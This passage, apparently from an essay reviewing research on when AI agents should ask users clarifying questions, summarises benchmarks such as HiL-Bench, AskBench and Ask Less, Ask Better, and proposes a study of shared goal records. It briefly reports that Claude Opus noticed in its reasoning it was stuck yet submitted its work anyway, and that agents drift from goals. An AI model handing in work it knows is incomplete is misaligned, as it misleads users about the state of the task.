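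The answer to one agent's question may also inform another agent's decision. Suppose the organiser needs 0.15 units of effort to answer the yes-or-no question about access and 0.2 to explain her purpose. If only the venue agent's booking matters, it should ask the yes-or-no question. But suppose the travel agent will later need to know whether early trains matter, and answering that would take the organiser 0.2 units. If both agents read one record, asking about her purpose gives them both what they need for 0.2 units. If the venue agent asks about access instead, the travel agent will still have to ask its own question 60% of the time, for an expected total of 0.27. If the agents keep separate notes, the travel agent has to ask either way, so the venue agent should again ask the yes-or-no question, which takes less effort to answer.

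### Whether requests come from missing goals

The MCP-Atlas results showed that agents do worse when they don't know the goal. But Gulati and colleagues chose tasks by the kind of information missing, so the results show how much a missing goal matters but not how often real requests come from one.

Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stopped give a rough idea of how often a goal record could make a question unnecessary. About half of the stops were to offer a choice or clarify a vague request, and a goal record might settle many of these. It would prevent few of the 44% in which the agent stopped to get test results, access or approval.

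An agent may also know the goal but not how to reach it. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2021) separated these needs in a simulated house, where an agent had to find an object such as a mug. At each step it could move or ask a simulated assistant to describe the agent's location, describe the goal or set an easier subgoal. It learned by trial and error which request helped most, and each request carried a penalty.

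In houses that were new to the agent, being able to ask an assistant raised its success rate by up to seven times. The agent outperformed one with perfect perception and a perfect description of the goal, because it could ask for subgoals. The assistant always knew the best route, but few organisers do. Still, a travel agent that fully understands why speakers must arrive on time may need to ask how to get them there during a strike.

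### Whether people can write the answers down in advance

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents have to discover missing information for themselves. They adapted 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half about repairing code and half about writing database queries. Human annotators put three to five "blockers" in each task. Of these, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One query asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick a stop had to be.

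The agent could put questions to a simulated person. A language model compared each question with the list of blockers and supplied the relevant answer, or replied "irrelevant question" if nothing matched. Trinh and colleagues measured recall, the share of blockers the agent resolved, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a blocker. They combined the two in a score called Ask-F1:

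Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 combines precision and recall, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows the share of tasks each model completed at least once in three attempts, first when it was given all the missing information and then when it had to ask for it.

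| Model | Queries, information supplied | Queries, had to ask | Query blockers resolved | Code, information supplied | Code, had to ask | Code blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

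The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best results with asking (38% on queries and 12% on code), but the drop is large either way.

Part of the drop comes from requiring an agent to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of 3.8 blockers, it will resolve them all in about 15% of attempts. Over three independent attempts, it will succeed at least once on about 39% of tasks, close to what Opus achieved. The low pass rates therefore understate how well the models handled individual decisions. The simulated person was also less helpful than a colleague, who might have answered a vague question with a useful hint.

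These results are the best argument for writing things down. An agent that starts with the information doesn't have to notice that it is missing and ask for it. But the annotators knew exactly which facts to supply because they had removed or obscured those facts themselves. An organiser writing a record before the work starts doesn't know exactly which facts to include.

In a further test, Trinh and colleagues gave Opus the query tasks and let it ask questions, but withheld the databases. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps showed up only when the agent looked at the data, and a person would probably have trouble foreseeing them too.

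An organiser can therefore record stable facts and preferences, such as a spending limit, in advance, but agents will have to ask about the rest during the work. Recording the answers can at least stop them from asking the same thing twice.

### Measuring how much questions demand

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask better questions when they check each question against such a record. They ran eight language models, from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-6-Astra, on 382 customer-service tasks in retail support, airline bookings, telecom support and online shopping. A language model played the customer, who began with a general request and gave details only when the agent asked.

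They counted only optional requests. If the company's rules required an agent to check a customer's identity or confirm an order, the exchange was free. For every other request q, they added up a "user-attention cost":

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)], where e(q) = 1 − r(q)/20 and w(q) = 1 − v(q)/10.

r is how easy the message is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer should be, from 0 to 10. A language model set both scores without seeing the reply. It gave a high v only if the answer was missing from the conversation, the agent's tools couldn't find it, the task needed it and the user could supply it. The general formula weights each penalty, but the researchers set both weights to 1.

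Each request therefore costs between 1 and 3 units. A clear, useful question with r = 16 and v = 8 costs 1.4. If the venue agent asks for the head count already on record, the message might be easy to read (r = 18) but worthless (v = 0), and would cost 2.1.

To check the formula, two professional annotators read 120 pairs of conversations. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of optional requests, so a plain count of questions couldn't distinguish them. When the annotators expressed a preference within these pairs, they called the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time (95% interval 65% to 85%).

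Nearly all of that agreement came from v. The value scores alone matched the annotators' choices 73.6% of the time, while the reading scores alone matched 57.3%, little better than chance. Reading effort may matter more than this suggests, because it varied little within pairs. The researchers also chose pairs with a cost difference of at least 0.5 units, so agreement would probably be lower on closer cases. The annotators were reading about someone else's conversation, which may feel different from being interrupted during their own work.

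### What limits on questions save and lose

Without a limit, the agents averaged 2.84 optional requests per session. Zhang and colleagues then set limits of one, two and three requests. Once an agent reached its limit, the system rejected further optional requests and instructed the agent to continue with the information it had.

| Limit | Reduction in user-attention cost | Reward lost, in points out of 100 | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
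|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| Two requests | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| Three requests | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because agents could do much of the work without asking anything. They earned 49.4 points with unlimited questions and about 35.4 with none, so asking added 14.0. With a limit of one question, they kept only about half of that gain, so the 86% figure for total reward kept makes the loss look smaller than it was.

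The size of the loss depended on the task. A limit of one message kept 93% of the gain from asking in online shopping, where a single message could ask for several preferences at once. In the other three domains, the same limit kept between 20% and 35%.

On average, agents' requests after the third earned 1.8 reward points per unit of cost, about half the usual rate. A limit of three requests therefore benefits a user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of cost. Telling agents to ask sparingly was much less effective than a limit, reducing the cost by only 16%.

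The number of questions is also a poor guide to their quality. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than it did without asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method. It listed possible interpretations of the user's needs and allowed a question if the answer was likely to make one interpretation sufficiently more probable. In the venue example, this measure would score the question about purpose at 0.6 and the question about access at 0.3, even though both lead to the same booking. Under the same limits, three GPT models asked questions about as often with the filter as without it, but the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower on a 100-point scale. The models also earned 4.6 fewer reward points at equal cost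 with the filter.

That result is evidence against this particular filter more than against the value-of-information rule, which would give those two venue questions the same score. But it suggests that agents can waste a limited number of questions on uncertainty that doesn't affect the task.

### Checking questions against a record

Zhang and colleagues added a review step to help agents choose better questions. Before sending an optional request, the agent made a second call to the same language model, which could approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it. This second call received a record with three parts: the user's exact words, a summary of the task so far, and links from the summary to its evidence. The agent could revise the summary but could only add to the user's words, not change them.

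With the same limits on questions, this review reduced user-attention cost by a further 13%. Agents sent 10.9% fewer optional requests, and average reward fell by less than a point. They removed 20% of the questions whose value the judge scored 4 or below, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above.

The researchers also removed parts of the record to see which ones mattered. The table compares each version with an agent that had the same limits but no review. The last two columns adjust for cost to show whether agents asked better questions, not just fewer. Cost and value are on scales of 0 to 100.

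| What the reviewer could read | Average cost | Average value of questions | Change in reward at equal cost | Change in value at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 13.7 | 69.2 | – | – |
| Recent conversation only | 12.8 | 68.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Recent conversation and summary | 12.3 | 70.6 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Recent conversation, summary and user's exact words | 12.0 | 71.5 | +0.2 | +1.7 |

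Review without memory made the agents slightly worse at choosing questions. Review with the full record improved the questions, but the change in reward was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason agents repeat questions is that they forget what users have already told them. In telecom support, GPT-6-Astra's rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% when the reviewer saw only the recent conversation. The rate fell to 18% when the reviewer saw more of the conversation, and to 1% when the user's exact words were kept. Customers would notice that difference even if the average reward barely changed.

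The improvement in value is less certain than the reduction in questions. On a sample of questions, scores from a second judge from another model family showed a gain of only 0.7 points, which could have been chance, compared with 3.5 points from the main judge. The second judge agreed with human annotators less often (77% of the time, compared with 90%), but the researchers had developed the scoring instructions using the main judge.

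The benefit also depends on how much users volunteer. In a smaller test, GPT-6-Astra could ask at most one question. The full review raised its reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the model asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions for users.

This experiment gives more direct evidence for keeping a record of goals than for sharing one. The record belonged to the agent and lasted for a single session. The user could not read it, correct a wrong summary or add a goal, and no second agent used it. In the workshop, this would be like the venue agent keeping notes that the organiser and the other agents never see.

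### When agents ask too little

Fewer questions are an improvement only if the agent still finds out what it needs. In the online shopping task, Zhang and colleagues withheld an average of 7.1 requirements per purchase, such as a size, a colour or a maximum price. Even when agents could ask unlimited questions, they uncovered only 31.1% of these requirements. So the shoppers' main problem was that agents asked too little and bought the wrong thing.

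At the same limits, agents with the review drew out 22.6% of the requirements, compared with 28.3% for agents without it. When the researchers compared agents that asked equally often, the review still lowered the share by 2.9 percentage points, so the loss did not come only from asking less. The reviewed agents asked nothing in 27% of sessions.

The reviewer had sometimes mistaken the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. A page that lists five waist sizes doesn't show which one the shopper wears. Almost 95% of the questions it blocked were about requirements that the initial request had left out, as were almost 94% of those it approved, so the reviewer was hardly separating these questions from others.

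Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to justify each question it blocked by citing an earlier answer from the user, naming a tool that would return the answer, or explaining why no answer would change what the agent did. With three GPT models, this raised the share of requirements the agent drew out from 27.9% to 33.2%, and reward rose by 5.2 points. The same rule appeared to hurt retail support in preliminary tests, where reward fell by 9.4 points, though that estimate was very uncertain. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing the failures, so it still needs a test on new shopping tasks.

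The venue agent could make the same mistake by treating a record that a hall offers round tables as evidence that the organiser wants them. A shared record should therefore keep facts about the world separate from what she wants. She could also correct a mistaken entry if she saw it, which the simulated shoppers could not do.

A different benchmark shows how often language models answer before they have the details. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built AskBench from existing questions in mathematics, medicine and general reasoning. They removed or blurred important details in 400 dialogues and added confident false claims to another 400. Another language model played the user, revealed details when asked and graded the final answer. The model under test normally had three turns and had to answer by the last one.

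The table shows the results for the dialogues with missing details. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one on missing details and the other on false claims. They rewarded questions about the relevant points and penalised early answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Obtained every missing detail before answering | Asked an unnecessary question afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
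| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% |

Gemini answered correctly far more often than it obtained every detail. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions, but some of the missing details probably didn't affect the answer. Of the two trained versions, the one trained on false claims obtained every detail more often but was no more accurate, so some of what it learned also made no difference, as with the extra 0.60 bits about the venue.

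Training can also make a model ask when it shouldn't. On a separate set of clear requests, the original Qwen always responded without asking, while the trained versions did so only 50% and 63% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues had some success training the model Qwen3 32B to ask selectively. They rewarded it 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, penalised it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a reward for the share of blockers it found. Both recall and precision improved on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database queries also helped with code, and vice versa. Reminding agents of recorded goals is therefore only one way to improve their questions, and it may do little for an agent that never notices a gap. In 45% of one class of failures, however, Opus recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

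### Whether agents notice a wrong entry

An agent that applies a record faithfully can still be wrong if the entry is false or out of date. AskBench's dialogues with false claims give some idea of how well models resist such errors. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84% of these dialogues correctly and corrected every false claim in about three-quarters of them.

Those claims were about mathematics, science or medicine, where a model can use its general knowledge to spot a mistake. An agent cannot use such knowledge to check an entry stating that the organiser wants to stay on campus. If she changed her mind yesterday, the agent can learn this only from her or from a recent message.

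Agents can also have a correct goal and stop following it. Molinaro and colleagues cite several studies in which agents drifted from the original objective over a long exchange. A persistent record of the goal might help, but only if the agent rereads it before each important decision. For the workshop, a sensible rule would require the venue agent to name the entry that supports a booking before it pays, much as the revised shopping rule required a reason for not asking.

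### Whether the record is worth maintaining

Users in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did no work to keep the record, because the system copied each reply automatically. The review and the record together added about 1.8 model calls, 15,000 tokens of text and eight seconds per session. That is little extra computing, but it doesn't include the work people would have to do to write, read and correct entries in a shared record.

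The saving per session was also small. Reviewed agents made 1.24 optional requests on average instead of 1.39, a reduction of 0.15. If each request takes 0.2 units of the organiser's effort, that saves her 0.03 units per session. An entry that takes 0.5 units to write and check over four weeks would need about seventeen such sessions to save as much effort as it took.

A shared representation of goals should help more in a longer project. A customer-service session is short, and the agent needs most answers only once. Over several weeks, three workshop agents might each need the same fact many times, and without a shared representation, each new session would begin with no memory of the last.

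A record also does not reduce the number of requests that someone's rules require. The agents in the experiment made about 3.7 required requests per session, more than twice as many as the optional ones. When Zhang and colleagues also applied a one-unit penalty to each required request, the saving from the review fell from 12.7% to 4.5%. The organiser's university may require her to approve every contract, however clearly she has stated her goals. Knowing the goals might make each contract easier to judge, but she would still have to read it.

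The record also creates work if agents keep asking her to approve entries. They would avoid much of this by filling the record mostly from answers she has already given.

### Comparing a shared record with a private one

Missing information about users' goals causes failures and probably some of agents' requests for input, but many requests have other causes. People can record stable preferences, but not every detail that will later matter. Agents repeat themselves less when they keep the user's exact words, but they can mistake other information for a preference. A record filled in automatically from earlier answers takes little effort to maintain. These experiments don't show whether a record that people read and edit saves more effort than it takes.

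An experiment could measure what sharing adds to remembering. Volunteers would each plan an event over two weeks with venue, travel and catering agents, all using the same model. The system would save every answer in the same way for everyone, so that the agents' access to their own notes stayed constant. The researchers would randomly assign each volunteer to one of four arrangements:

- Each agent keeps its own notes.
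- All three agents use one record, which the person can't see.
- All three agents use one record, which the person can read but not change.
- All three agents use one record, which the person can read and edit.

Comparing the first two arrangements would show the benefit of sharing answers among agents. Comparing the second with the fourth would show the benefit of including the person, and the third would show how much of that benefit comes from reading alone. In every arrangement, the person could still send instructions and answer questions.

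The researchers would plant three events in the project. Two agents would need the same fact at different times, to test whether the second asks for it again. The researchers would also add a false inference to the agents' notes, such as a preference for a particular hotel chain. Halfway through, they would tell the volunteer that the budget had fallen by £1,000 and see how long each agent kept using the old figure.

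Judges who don't know which arrangement a volunteer had should rate whether each exchange was necessary. Counting messages wouldn't be enough, because a good record can make more questions worth asking. The researchers should also measure how many requirements the finished event met, how many planted errors reached a booking, how much strain people reported, and how long they spent on the record. They should report optional and required requests separately.

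If a shared record that only the agents could see did as well on all of these measures as one people could edit, the benefit would come from the agents' pooled memory, and there would be little reason to ask people to maintain the record. Sharing it with people would have its own value if they corrected the hotel preference before an agent paid for rooms, and did so in less time than they would have spent repairing the mistake.

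The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose people with the hidden common record answer ten optional requests on average, with a standard deviation of four, and an editable record would reduce the average to eight. The study would need about 64 people in each group, or 256 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulated users would be cheaper and could help with a pilot, but they wouldn't forget to update the budget or get tired of reading the record unless the researchers programmed them to.
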